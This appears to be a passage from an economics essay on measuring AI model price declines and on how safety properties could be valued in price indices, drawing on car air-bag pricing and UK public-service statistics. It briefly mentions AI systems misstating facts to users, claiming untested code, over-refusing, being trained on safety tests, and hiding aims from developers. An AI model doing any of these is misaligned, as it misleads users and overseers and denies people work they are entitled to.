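The planned test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. It was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because those benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu also tested whether equally capable models released in different years did equally well on each anchor. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed, including GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Contamination could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

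Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the measured price decline changed much more. The table gives the declines in logs per year, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
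| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

For example, suppose model A costs $1 and model B costs $4, and a year later model C appears at $4. On one scale, their capabilities are 1, 3 and 4. From A to B, the price quadruples over two units of capability, so it doubles with each unit. At that rate, C would have cost $8 a year earlier, so the price of its level of capability has halved.

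On another scale, the same models score 1, 5 and 6. The order is the same, and C is still one unit better than B. But the price now quadruples over four units, so each unit raises it by only 41 percent. C would have cost $5.66 a year earlier, so the price has fallen by 29 percent. In logs, that is exactly half the fall on the first scale.

Much the same happened in Zhu's data. With the estimates treated as exact, removing the six anchors increased the rise in average capability only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it reduced the typical log price difference for one standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48. The two scales differed most in the earliest windows, where this price difference was 1.24 with all the anchors and 0.27 without the six.

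The lower figures can't be treated as the corrected ones. With plausible values, the drop from 0.51 to 0.34 is too uncertain to show that removing the anchors made any difference. The remaining anchors may not be clean either. According to an appendix to Zhu's paper, the planned test flagged all three anchors it could cover, and all three are still in the reduced scale. However, the hedonic index fell faster than the matched-model index in all six versions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

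This matters for safety because researchers often defend a scale by showing that it ranks models much like another scale does. Zhu's scale also passed that check, and its rank correlation with another published capability index was 0.93. Agreement on rankings may be enough to choose the safer of two models, but to calculate safety per dollar, we need to know how much safer it is.

Suppose a developer spends $1 million to raise the share of harmful requests its model refuses from 90 to 99 percent, and another $1 million to reach 99.9 percent. In percentage points, the second million bought a tenth as much safety as the first. On a scale like Zhu's, the two improvements are 2.40 and 2.31 units, so productivity hardly changed. Both scales rank the three versions in the same order, and we can't tell from the test scores which scale is better. Percentage points are better if harm is proportional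 to the number of harmful requests answered, but they may greatly understate the value of the second improvement if a determined attacker can keep trying and needs only one answer.

Perfect scores are also a problem because the logit of 100 percent is infinite. Zhu replaced them with 99.9 percent, and halving that adjustment barely changed the price index. The choice could matter more for safety, where many models score close to perfect. Using 99.99 percent instead would add 2.3 units to the logit of each perfect score, about as much as an improvement from 90 to 99 percent.

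Safety tests can also be contaminated, because developers can train a model on published safety prompts or close imitations of them. The model may then improve much more on the test than on harmful requests it has never seen, even if the ranking of models stays the same. Anyone building a safety index should therefore remove the suspect tests and recalculate the size of the improvement, as Zhu did for prices. The source of the scores also matters. Developers themselves reported 40 percent of the scores on Zhu's anchors, compared with 19 percent on the other benchmarks.

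### Why other studies find faster declines

The OECD's index is the nearest comparison. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 80 percent in two years, which Zhu converts to a log decline of 0.88 a year. The newer OECD brief reports a fall of nearly 80 percent for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.7 a year in logs. Both rates are within the range of Zhu's central estimates, although the periods differ and the earlier index also covered images and sound.

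The OECD measures a language model's quality as a weighted average of benchmark scores for general knowledge, graduate-level science, new problems and people's preferences between answers. The OECD's method note, *AIKoD data*, includes the formula but not the weights, so readers cannot tell how far a more popular style of answer could offset a lower science score.

Other researchers choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this for several scores on each of six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark.

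*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. It fitted the logarithm of that cost to the benchmark score and time, which is close to a hedonic regression with the score on one test as the only characteristic. For models that offered the best combinations of price and performance, costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that costs on five benchmarks had fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later.

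| Study | What stays constant | Price of | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The listing | A token | 2025–2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Estimated capability | A token | 2025–2026 | 1.7 |
| OECD, language models | Weighted benchmark average | A token | 2024–2026 | About 2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | A full benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 |
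| Roodman | Score on one benchmark | Reaching that score | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Epoch AI | Score on one benchmark | A token | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 |

The faster rates exceed the index partly because they track the models that are the best value, while an index averages over all models, including many that are poor value. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the annual factor by which prices fell for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3 to 3.8. But most of the gap must have other causes, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

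Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The period also matters, because Epoch AI's data include the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The unit matters too, since newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens. The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark instead rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

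Epoch AI and Roodman tracked the cheapest model above a fixed score. Unlike an index, this method doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale, because the researcher only needs to know whether a model has reached that score, although contamination can still let a model pass. A safety version could track the cheapest way to meet a fixed standard, such as refusing 99 percent of a set of harmful requests while answering 99 percent of a set of harmless ones. But each standard would have its own price, and combining those prices would again require weights.

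### Adding safety to the regression

All of these studies define quality as capability. Zhu's 64 benchmarks include no test of refusals or misuse resistance. The closest to an honesty test is SimpleQA Verified, which measures whether factual answers are correct. A higher score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, raises a model's measured quality, although the same skill could make the model more dangerous if misused. If a provider added a safeguard that raised the price by 5 percent and left the benchmark scores unchanged, the index would count the whole increase as inflation.

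The obvious remedy is to add safety scores to the equation:

ln pₑₜ = α + βθₑ + γ₁Rₑₜ + γ₂Hₑₜ + γ₃Fₑₜ + γ₄Aₑₜ + γ₅Mₑₜ + δₜ + uₑₜ

R stands for robustness, H for honesty and M for misuse resistance. Refusal accuracy needs two terms. F is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, and A is the percentage of harmless requests it answers. Each γ is an implicit price. If γ₃ were 0.01 and γ₄ were 0.03, an extra point of F would add about 1 percent to the price and an extra point of A about 3 percent. In an index with these weights, a one-point rise in A would offset a three-point fall in F.

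No one appears to have published an estimate of this equation, and Zhu's review of related work includes none. The first obstacle is the lack of comparable scores. Developers mostly test their own models on their own prompts, but the regression requires results from the same tests for hundreds of models from many companies. The tests would have to cover each model as customers buy it, with the provider's safeguards switched on. Someone would also have to repeat them regularly, because a provider can change its safeguards without changing the model's name. Applying the results of a single round to earlier months would have the same weakness as Zhu's token counts.

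The data must also contain models that differ in safety but not in capability. If more capable models are usually safer too, the regression cannot separate what customers pay for safety from what they pay for capability. The safety coefficient could also pick up other differences between companies and their models. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Yet *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) found that customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used the Claude model more. Part of the reason may be that Google initially limited use of its model. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that benchmarks miss.

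Adding a term for each developer would remove the effect of brands, but it would also discard every difference in safety between developers. The clearest evidence would come from providers that sell the same model with different safeguards, because the underlying capability would be the same.

Finally, the regression needs the prices customers actually pay and the amounts they buy. Zhu had only list prices and weighted every listing equally regardless of use, so a model sold by several providers counted several times. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by tokens increased the measured price decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year in logs. Large customers often negotiate private discounts and may also care most about safeguards. If so, list prices would misrepresent what safety is worth even to buyers.

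## Which safety properties buyers pay for

If someone collected the missing safety scores and included them in the price regression, the coefficients would show what buyers pay for each property, but buyers mostly pay for what benefits them. A safeguard that stops a criminal from using a model to write malware mainly benefits the malware's potential victims, who have no part in the sale. Official statisticians had the same problem with cars, which have some equipment that protects the people inside and some that protects everyone else.

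### Pollution equipment and air bags

By 1970, American car makers had to fit anti-pollution devices, and they charged buyers for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to decide whether its price index should treat the resulting car as a better product or as the same product at a higher price. Its paper *The Treatment of Mandated Pollution Control Measures in the CPI* describes how the agency changed its mind twice. In October 1970, it decided to count the cost of the devices as a price increase, because the buyer got the same service from the car with or without them.

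In March 1971, a committee of three government agencies reversed that decision. It concluded that the devices were part of the car industry's real output and that the consumer price index should treat them as the output statistics did. For the next 28 years, the Bureau subtracted their cost from car prices as a quality improvement. In January 1999, the Bureau returned to the original rule for the consumer index but kept the adjustment in the producer and trade indices.

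The quality adjustment made a large difference to the index for new cars, which rose by 174.2 percent between December 1968 and December 1997, or 3.5 percent a year. Without the adjustment, it would have risen by 230.2 percent, or 4.2 percent a year. If we deflated the same spending on cars by each version, the adjusted one would give about 20 percent more output in 1997. The effect built up faster for motor fuel, whose price index rose by 7.5 percent in the four years to December 1997 but would have risen by 15.4 percent if the Bureau had not counted cleaner petrol as an improvement.

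The Bureau explains its present rule with an imaginary law requiring tyres to have a new tread that reduces wear on highways but makes no difference to the driver. The Bureau would count the extra cost of the tyres as a price increase, just as it would count a road tax on tyres. If the new tread also made the tyres last longer, the Bureau would subtract the value of the extra mileage, because drivers would ordinarily pay for that.

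Safety features still count as quality under this rule, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics can assign their benefit to individuals. In its guidelines for new vehicles, the Bureau gives the example of a car with $540 of new safety equipment, including extra air bags and a lane departure warning, and an $84 change to the fuel tank to meet an emissions standard. If the price rose by $624 and nothing else changed, the producer index would record no increase, while the consumer index would record an increase of $84, leaving aside the retail mark-up.

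It isn't always clear who benefits from a piece of equipment. The $540 includes $120 for a rear-view camera, which largely protects people standing behind the car. In 1980, new requirements reduced emissions both directly and by improving fuel economy, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not separate the two effects. These adjustments are still a substantial part of measured price changes. According to the Bureau's *Report on Quality Changes for 2022 Model Vehicles*, quality changes accounted for $196 of the average $560 increase in light-truck list prices.

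### Why the consumer index leaves out clean air

The reasoning behind the 1970 decision came from the economist Robert Pollak. He accepted that cleaner air affects the cost of living, since a family that breathes better air may need less money to be equally well off. But he argued that statisticians could not include this effect because they knew neither the quality of the environment nor how much it matters to each household compared with the things it buys.

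He also argued that an index must treat such benefits consistently. If it gives cars credit for cleaner exhaust, it should also count changes in the weather, population, the fuel that power stations burn and the number of people who cycle to work. If the equipment increases fuel consumption, the pollution from the extra fuel should count against it. The Bureau had been adjusting car prices for cleaner air but not electricity prices, even when power companies had to install smokestack scrubbers. It had valued the car equipment at cost, and did not claim that the cost equalled the value of the cleaner air.

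In *Green Price Indices*, Banzhaf (2002) proposes two ways to include the environment and other public goods in a cost-of-living index, and argues that both are practical and consistent with theory.

Pollak's demand for consistency would also apply to a safety index. Suppose an index credits a developer for making its model harder to misuse, because this protects the public. It should also subtract credit if the model has become more capable and each successful misuse does more damage. A developer could improve all its safeguards while the total risk from its products increased. An index that counted only the safeguards would miss that increase, much as a consumer price index would miss added pollution if it counted cleaner exhaust but ignored the number of cars.

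### User value and resource cost

The Bureau can treat the same device differently in two indices because the indices measure different things. Economists had long disagreed about whether to value a quality change by what it is worth to the user or by what it costs to produce. Triplett (1982), in *Concepts of Quality in Input and Output Price Measures*, showed that each side was right for one kind of index.

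He imagines one industry that makes computers and another that uses them to make gadgets. A price index for the gadget industry's inputs measures how much more it costs to produce the same number of gadgets. For this purpose, a computer is better if it helps produce more gadgets or lowers the cost of producing them, so the quality adjustment should equal the computer's extra value to the user.

A price index for the computer industry's output has to hold the industry's resources constant. If new computers take more labour and materials to build with the same technology, the industry has produced more, whether or not anyone wanted the improvement. The quality adjustment should therefore equal the cost of the extra resources.

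The consumer price index is an input index in which households take the place of the gadget industry. An anti-pollution device adds to the car industry's output because it takes resources to make, but it adds little or nothing to what the buyer gets from the car. As in Rosen's model, the cost of making a feature and its value to the buyer are usually similar in a competitive market, but they can differ greatly when the law requires the feature.

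Critics of the resource-cost method objected that it could not handle computers, which became better while becoming cheaper. Triplett replied that the critics were comparing costs under two technologies. Suppose an old computer cost $1,000 to build last year and a better one costs $900 this year. With last year's technology, the better one would have cost $1,400, so the improvement is worth $400. With this year's technology, the old one would cost $700, so the improvement is worth $200. Either answer is legitimate, but statisticians often know only the $1,000 and the $900. In its car indices, the Bureau makes no adjustment for improvements that cost nothing extra.

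People who fund safety work usually want to know how much harm it prevents, whoever would have suffered it. Neither user value nor resource cost measures this, because user value leaves out harm to strangers and resource cost counts an expensive safeguard as output even if it prevents nothing. But user value may be close to the right measure where the buyer is the main person at risk, so in those cases it matters how well market prices reflect it.

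### What car buyers pay for their own safety

Economists have used car prices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. For example, if 10,000 buyers each pay $500 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, made the first estimate of the value of a statistical life from the car market, $3.357 million in 1986 dollars. Their hedonic regression, which Viscusi and Aldy describe in a 2003 review, relates the average price of each car model to its rate of fatal accidents and to features such as size, power, reliability and fuel economy. The implicit price of a lower accident rate gives the value of a statistical life.

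Dreyfus and Viscusi (1995) used the same approach with data on almost 3,000 households, and accounted for safety and fuel savings arriving over the life of the car. In 2000 dollars, their estimates range from $3.8 million to $5.4 million, compared with $5.13 million for Atkinson and Halvorsen. These figures are roughly in line with estimates based on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. So a hedonic regression can produce plausible weights for a safety property that protects the buyer.

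These figures measure the value of safety only if buyers know how much the risk differs between car models, and if the accident rate reflects the car rather than its drivers. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, noted in 1991 that a car may have a high death rate only because it attracts dangerous drivers. Incident counts for AI models would have the same fault, since a model popular with criminals will be involved in more crimes than an equally secure one that they ignore.

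Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, used air bags to get around some of these problems. A 1991 law required all new American cars to have a driver's air bag by the 1996 model year and a passenger's air bag by 1997. Manufacturers added air bags to different models at different times. The study compares used cars from just before each model's change with otherwise similar cars from just after it.

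A driver's air bag prevented about 20 deaths per million vehicles each year. If it lasts ten years, it prevents about one death per 5,000 cars, so a buyer who pays $2,000 for it values a statistical life at about $10 million, ignoring any discount for later years. In 1991, the estimated price premium for an air bag was between $2,000 and $8,000 in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by between $300 and $1,100 a year and was negative by the early 2000s.

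The study attributes this decline to a change in which buyers set the price, not to air bags saving fewer lives. When air bags were rare, the people who wanted them most bought them and set the price. As air bags spread, the price came to depend on people who cared less about them, or who distrusted them after news reports in 1996 and 1997 about the danger to small children and short drivers. The main estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from $6.6 million to $13 million for the median buyer, and from −$9.6 million to $2.9 million for a buyer at the 25th percentile. An index weighted by market price would have valued the same air bag at thousands of dollars in one year and at a negative amount a decade later.

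Car buyers also had far better information than buyers of AI models have. Rohlfs and colleagues counted 318 articles in three American publications between 1990 and 2000 that mentioned both air bags and risk, and many of them gave figures for lives saved. The government recorded every death. Even so, only 17 percent of Americans in one survey thought their risk of dying in a car accident was above average, while 41 percent thought it was below. People who underestimate their risk will probably pay too little to reduce it.

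Car prices are also a poor measure of the safety of people outside the car. For vehicles of the 1995 to 1999 model years, *An Analysis of Traffic Deaths* compares the risk to a model's own driver with the risk to drivers of other vehicles in the same crashes. Sport utility vehicles were on average about as risky for their own drivers as midsize and large cars. When the study added the risk to other drivers, most cars were safer than the average sport utility vehicle. A regression that includes only the owner's risk would miss that difference, and buyers have little reason to pay for other drivers' safety.

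### Which AI safety properties benefit the buyer

Over-refusal mainly harms the buyer. A hospital whose assistant refuses questions about drug doses has paid for answers it doesn't get, and its staff notice at once. If prices reflect any safety property well, they should reflect this one. A low refusal rate on harmless requests may be so closely tied to usefulness that a regression cannot separate it from capability.

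Honesty also benefits the buyer, but is harder to observe. A software company would pay for a coding assistant that admits it hasn't run the tests, provided the company can identify such assistants before buying. Whether the buyer benefits also depends on who uses the model. If a travel agency deploys a chatbot that misstates the refund rules in the agency's favour, the travellers bear the cost. The agency pays for the model, so its preferences determine the implicit price of honesty.

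Buyers have good reason to pay for robustness to prompt injection, because it protects their own data, but robustness to jailbreaks usually protects someone else. A single robustness score that averaged the two would have an implicit price between theirs, which would be too low for resistance to prompt injection and too high for resistance to jailbreaks.

Misuse resistance mostly protects other people, much as anti-pollution equipment does. A law-abiding customer gains almost nothing when a model becomes harder to use for fraud, and may lose out if the safeguards slow the model or block legitimate work. Customers who want to misuse the model would pay less for a resistant one. The implicit price of misuse resistance is therefore probably near zero and could be negative. Refusing harmful requests is similar, except where the person at risk is the user, as with self-harm.

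### A safety gain that leaves the index unchanged

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and sells a trillion tokens a year, earning $10 million in revenue. Each year, 1,000 people try to use the model for fraud, and 400 succeed. The provider then adds a safeguard that costs $1 per million tokens, or $1 million a year, and reduces the number who succeed to 50. The model is otherwise the same, so honest customers see no difference and the provider cannot raise the price above $10.

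Misuse resistance has improved by 35 percentage points, but its implicit price is zero, so the improvement doesn't raise measured quality. The hedonic index stays at 100 and deflated output at $10 million. But if each fraud costs its victims $10,000, the safeguard prevents $3.5 million of harm a year, or $3.50 per million tokens, at a cost of $1 million.

The result would differ if the statistician valued the safeguard at its cost or at the harm it prevents. The table shows the change in the quality-adjusted price when the statistician subtracts each value from the new price, as the Bureau does for cars. The last column shows the change if the provider passes on the cost.

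| Value given to the safeguard, per million tokens | Price stays at $10 | Price rises to $11 |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers pay for it: $0 | 0% | +10% |
| What it costs: $1 | −10% | 0% |
| Harm it prevents: $3.50 | −35% | −25% |

With market weights, a provider that adds the safeguard can at best leave the index unchanged. If the safeguard makes the model refuse one more harmless request in a hundred, and buyers pay 3 percent less for such a model, the index records a fall in quality.

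A negative implicit price would be worse, because a provider that removed its safeguards would appear to have improved its product. If the data include safeguards but not the legitimate requests they block, the regression may give misuse resistance a negative coefficient because customers pay less for the models with the strictest safeguards.

### Why buyers might pay to protect others

The example assumes that the provider's customers suffer no consequences when someone misuses the model. In practice, a company may have to compensate victims, pay a fine or deal with bad publicity if its chatbot helps a fraudster. A bank or government department may also refuse to buy a model that fails a security review. These give customers a reason to pay for safety that benefits other people.

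Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out the consequences in a theoretical model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies. The model lowers their operating costs, but its mistakes cost them money through lost reputation or penalties. A company's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training the model has had, and β describes how quickly accidents decline with more training. The term b measures how much accidents cost the company, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. If the company pays for all the training itself, it chooses the amount

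k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is how much its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of training. If β is 1, then making accidents four times as costly to the company doubles the amount of training it buys. If b is zero, it buys none.

A company's willingness to pay for safety depends on how much of the harm it bears. If the law made it pay a tenth of its victims' losses and nobody else noticed the accidents, it would value prevention at a tenth of the harm avoided. The implicit price of misuse resistance could rise after a court ruling, even if the models and the harm they caused stayed the same.

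The model provider receives only part of what the companies would pay, so the fee for a safer model understates what the safety is worth even to them. With subscription fees, the provider's share of the companies' gains equals its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose its share is one half, and it needs four times as much training data to double the benefit to each company. If the companies still do some safety training of their own, the provider then invests only a quarter of what would maximise the whole industry's profit.

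Competition has the opposite effect. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each company generally spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. Part of what it pays for safety therefore reflects the value of winning customers from rivals. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and the main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers from accidents. The results explain why the price of safety might be positive, but they are not an estimate of it from market data.

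There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. Fradkin found a preference for a more expensive Claude model, which could reflect demand for safety but has other possible explanations. Procurement rules can also produce misleading coefficients. If a government department requires a model to block 95 percent of attacks, improving from 94 to 95 percent may be worth a large contract, while improving from 95 to 99 percent may be worth nothing. A regression that assigns the same price to every percentage point would misprice both improvements.

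If every seller must include a safeguard, a hedonic regression can no longer estimate its price. All American cars made since 1998 have had two air bags, so researchers cannot compare the prices of newer cars with and without them. Regulation may make companies willing to pay for safety, but it also removes the product differences needed to measure how much they would pay.

### Asking people instead

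Researchers can also run choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary products whose prices and features are varied at random. If people are equally likely to choose an assistant at $20 a month and a more honest one at $25, the extra honesty is worth $5 a month to them. This method works even when no company sells the safer version.

Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment in which about 5,000 American adults each make ten choices among AI assistants. The assistants differ in features such as performance, conditions of access, monthly fee and whether a company or a public body provides them. The registered description lists no safety feature, although the same design could include one.

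Air bags give some reason for caution about survey answers. In 1990, 29 percent of American consumers said they would pay an extra $500 for an air bag, and by 1992 the figure was 44 percent. That $500 is about $800 in 2010 dollars, well below the premium of at least $2,000 that Rohlfs and colleagues estimated for 1991. The two results are compatible if the few cars with air bags went to the people who valued them most. But an index that used the survey average would have weighted air bags very differently from one that used the market price.

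The answer also depends on whether people are choosing as buyers or as citizens. In 1984, 60 percent of Americans supported a law requiring air bags in all cars. Six years later, about half that share said they would pay $500 for one, though the comparison is rough because the survey questions also differed. The gap could be much larger for misuse resistance, because a safeguard on a buyer's own model mostly protects other people, whereas a rule would also protect the buyer from everyone else's models.

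## Where weights come from when there is no market price

State schools and public hospitals have no market prices either, because their users mostly don't pay for them directly. Statisticians who compile national accounts still have to add a knee operation to a year of teaching. They have tried several of the substitutes for market weights that a safety index could use, and have published a good deal about what went wrong.

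### Weighting by cost

When a service has no market price, statisticians usually use its cost as the weight. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts how often a service carries out each activity, then weights the growth in each count by that activity's share of spending in the earlier of the two years compared. Suppose a hospital spends 80 percent of its budget on operations and 20 percent on consultations. If it does 5 percent more operations and 10 percent more consultations, its output grows by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percent.

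*The Atkinson review* (2005) set out the principles that the ONS still follows. It kept cost weights because nothing better was feasible at the time. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) also defends them, on the grounds that a government presumably wouldn't pay more for a service than it thinks the service is worth, so the cost is at least a lower limit on the value. But it concedes that cost is a weak measure of value, and recommends replacing it where there is clear evidence for something better.

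Cost weights understate output when a service finds a cheaper way to do the same job. Suppose a hospital replaces 200 knees a year. In the first year, 100 patients stay overnight, at £6,000 each, and 100 go home the same day, at £4,000 each. In the second year, 50 stay overnight and 150 go home the same day. The hospital replaces just as many knees, but its output measured at first-year costs falls from £1 million to £900,000. Spending also falls by 10 percent, so measured productivity doesn't change despite the saving.

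The UK Statistics Authority recommended giving both kinds of operation the same weight, an average of their costs. The ONS adopted this in 2025 and has revised its figures back to 2014. At £5,000 per knee, the hospital's output stays at £1 million and its productivity rises by 11 percent. The ONS made the same change for ambulance crews, whose measured output used to be lower when they treated a patient at home instead of driving them to hospital.

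A safety index with cost weights would have this fault too. If a developer replaced human reviewers with an automatic filter that caught the same misuse for a tenth of the money, its safety output would appear to fall. To correct this, someone has to decide which activities are equivalent. Hospitals have a classification that groups patients by diagnosis and procedure, but AI developers have no agreed list of which safeguards are equivalent.

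Counting the wrong activity can distort a measure of output. When Britain merged six welfare benefits into one, Universal Credit, a single case file replaced several. The UK Statistics Authority calculates that a simple count of files could have shown productivity falling by up to 86 percent, even though the merger was meant to remove duplicated work. The ONS withdrew its measure in 2018 and now weights files by the benefits paid through them. A count of safeguards would be similarly misleading if a developer merged six filters into one that worked better.

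Where the ONS has no usable count of output, it assumes that output equals inputs. It still does this for about a third of public services, including defence, where, as in AI safety, much of the benefit is things that don't happen. Measured productivity in these services therefore can't rise or fall. Anyone who uses spending on AI safety to measure progress makes the same assumption.

### Adjusting for outcomes

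The ONS adjusts many of its counts for quality, and this can reverse the result. In 2023, the latest year with annual figures, output from British courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose by 2.9 percent without the adjustment but fell by 4.7 percent with it. Court cases took longer, offenders committed more new crimes, and prisons recorded more self-harm and serious assaults.

To combine outcomes like these, the ONS takes weights from other sources. It sorts prison incidents into deaths, severe incidents and less severe ones, and weights them by what workplace injuries cost society. It weights repeat offences by a crime severity score, and pupils' well-being by the share of school funding meant for deprived pupils. For young people leaving care, it gives suitable housing and employment equal weight. The ONS publishes these choices, so anyone can dispute them, for example by arguing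 that the cost of a workplace injury may be a poor guide to the harm done by a prison assault.

A safety index could take its weights from a similar source in the same way, perhaps from court awards to victims of fraud and medical negligence. A comparable figure would be much harder to find for a model that deceives the people monitoring it.

Prison statistics also offer a way to handle near-perfect scores. If escapes fall from two a year to one, an index based on the percentage change in escapes would jump, because the number has halved. The ONS therefore measures how far escapes stay below a baseline of 0.05 percent of the prison population. With 80,000 prisoners, the baseline is 40, so the margin grows from 38 to 39, an improvement of 2.6 percent. This keeps the index stable, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline, which is an old government target. With a baseline of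 10, the same change would count as an improvement of 12.5 percent.

Atkinson's principles also require statisticians to count only the part of an outcome that the service caused. People become healthier when they give up smoking, whether or not a doctor helped them. Similarly, misuse of one company's model may fall because criminals have moved to another company's.

The UK Statistics Authority says the question of how to weight several outcomes of the same service is still unresolved. It wants the weights to reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible. The sources it considers include surveys, votes, laws, effects on well-being and the time people choose to spend on an activity. The question has become more pressing because the UK plans to include quality adjustments in its GDP figures for the first time since 2010.

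### Asking the public: quality-adjusted life years

Healthcare has one of the most developed ways of valuing outcomes. British healthcare productivity rose by 2.0 percent in 2023 before quality adjustment and by 2.8 percent after it. The difference partly reflects changes in survival after operations and in waiting times. Patients' own reports of their health after treatment were missing that year, so the Office for National Statistics used fixed values from older research.

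Part of this adjustment uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines the length of life with its quality. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. A treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 2 QALYs, the same as a treatment that adds two years in full health.

The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks people to choose between ten years with, say, severe back pain and a shorter life in full health. If someone finds seven healthy years as good as ten painful ones, the weight is 0.7. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the pain for certain and a treatment that either cures it or kills them. If the lowest chance of a cure they would accept is 90 percent, the weight is 0.9. The two methods often give different weights for the same condition.

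The EQ-5D, a common questionnaire, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. With five levels for each, it has 3,125 possible states, which is too many to ask people about. Researchers ask people to value a sample of these states and use a regression to estimate the values of the rest. This is much like a hedonic regression, except that value is measured in years of life instead of money.

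The calculation depends on some strong assumptions. It counts a year with a condition the same whether it is the first or the tenth, although people may adapt to the condition or find it harder to bear over time. It also counts a QALY the same whoever receives it, so improving five people's lives by 0.2 for a year counts as much as giving one year in full health to someone who would otherwise die. Many people would rather help whoever is worst off. The weights also depend on who answers, since patients often rate their own condition higher than healthy people who imagine it do.

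A survey could produce weights for safety properties in a similar way. Suppose the typical respondent would accept 200 needless refusals to prevent one answer that helps a fraudster. To apply these per-event weights to test scores, we also need to know how common each kind of request is. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests and one harmful one. A one-point fall in over-refusal would prevent 10 needless refusals. A one-point rise in refusals of harmful requests would prevent 0.01 harmful answers, which is worth as much as preventing 2 needless refusals. The one-point fall in over-refusal therefore counts five times as much, even though respondents consider a harmful answer 200 times worse than a needless refusal.

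Asking people how much they would pay to avoid a harm could work for harms they can imagine. Most people know what pain is like, and many know someone who has lost money to a scam, but few have any basis for judging how bad it would be for a model to hide its aims from its developer. People also have trouble with small probabilities. In surveys about rare risks, they often offer about the same amount to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to remove one of 1 in 10,000.

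### Asking experts: quality-adjusted research years

Experts may understand unfamiliar risks better than the public, and official statisticians sometimes rely on their judgement. Denmark, for example, uses expert judgement to weight quality in the treatment of a limited set of illnesses, according to The Productivity Institute's *Public Sector Productivity*.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used expert judgement to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as robustness to hostile inputs. The number of QARYs from one person is

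QARYs = ∫ L × E × A × R × P × D × S dt

over a career of up to 60 years. L is the amount of research labour, E is the weight for the person's role, A is ability, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity compared with the person's peak, D is the discount for later work, and S is the probability that the person is still in the field. The benefit of a programme is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

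A scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) has a relevance of 10, and research on making models averse to seeking power has a relevance of 100. The formula multiplies the weights, so their effect can be very large. The Center estimated that paying one scientist for one year would produce 84 QARYs. It assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, and then reduced the resulting 100 slightly for time and productivity.

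| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| One scientist, one year on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a research conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a research conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

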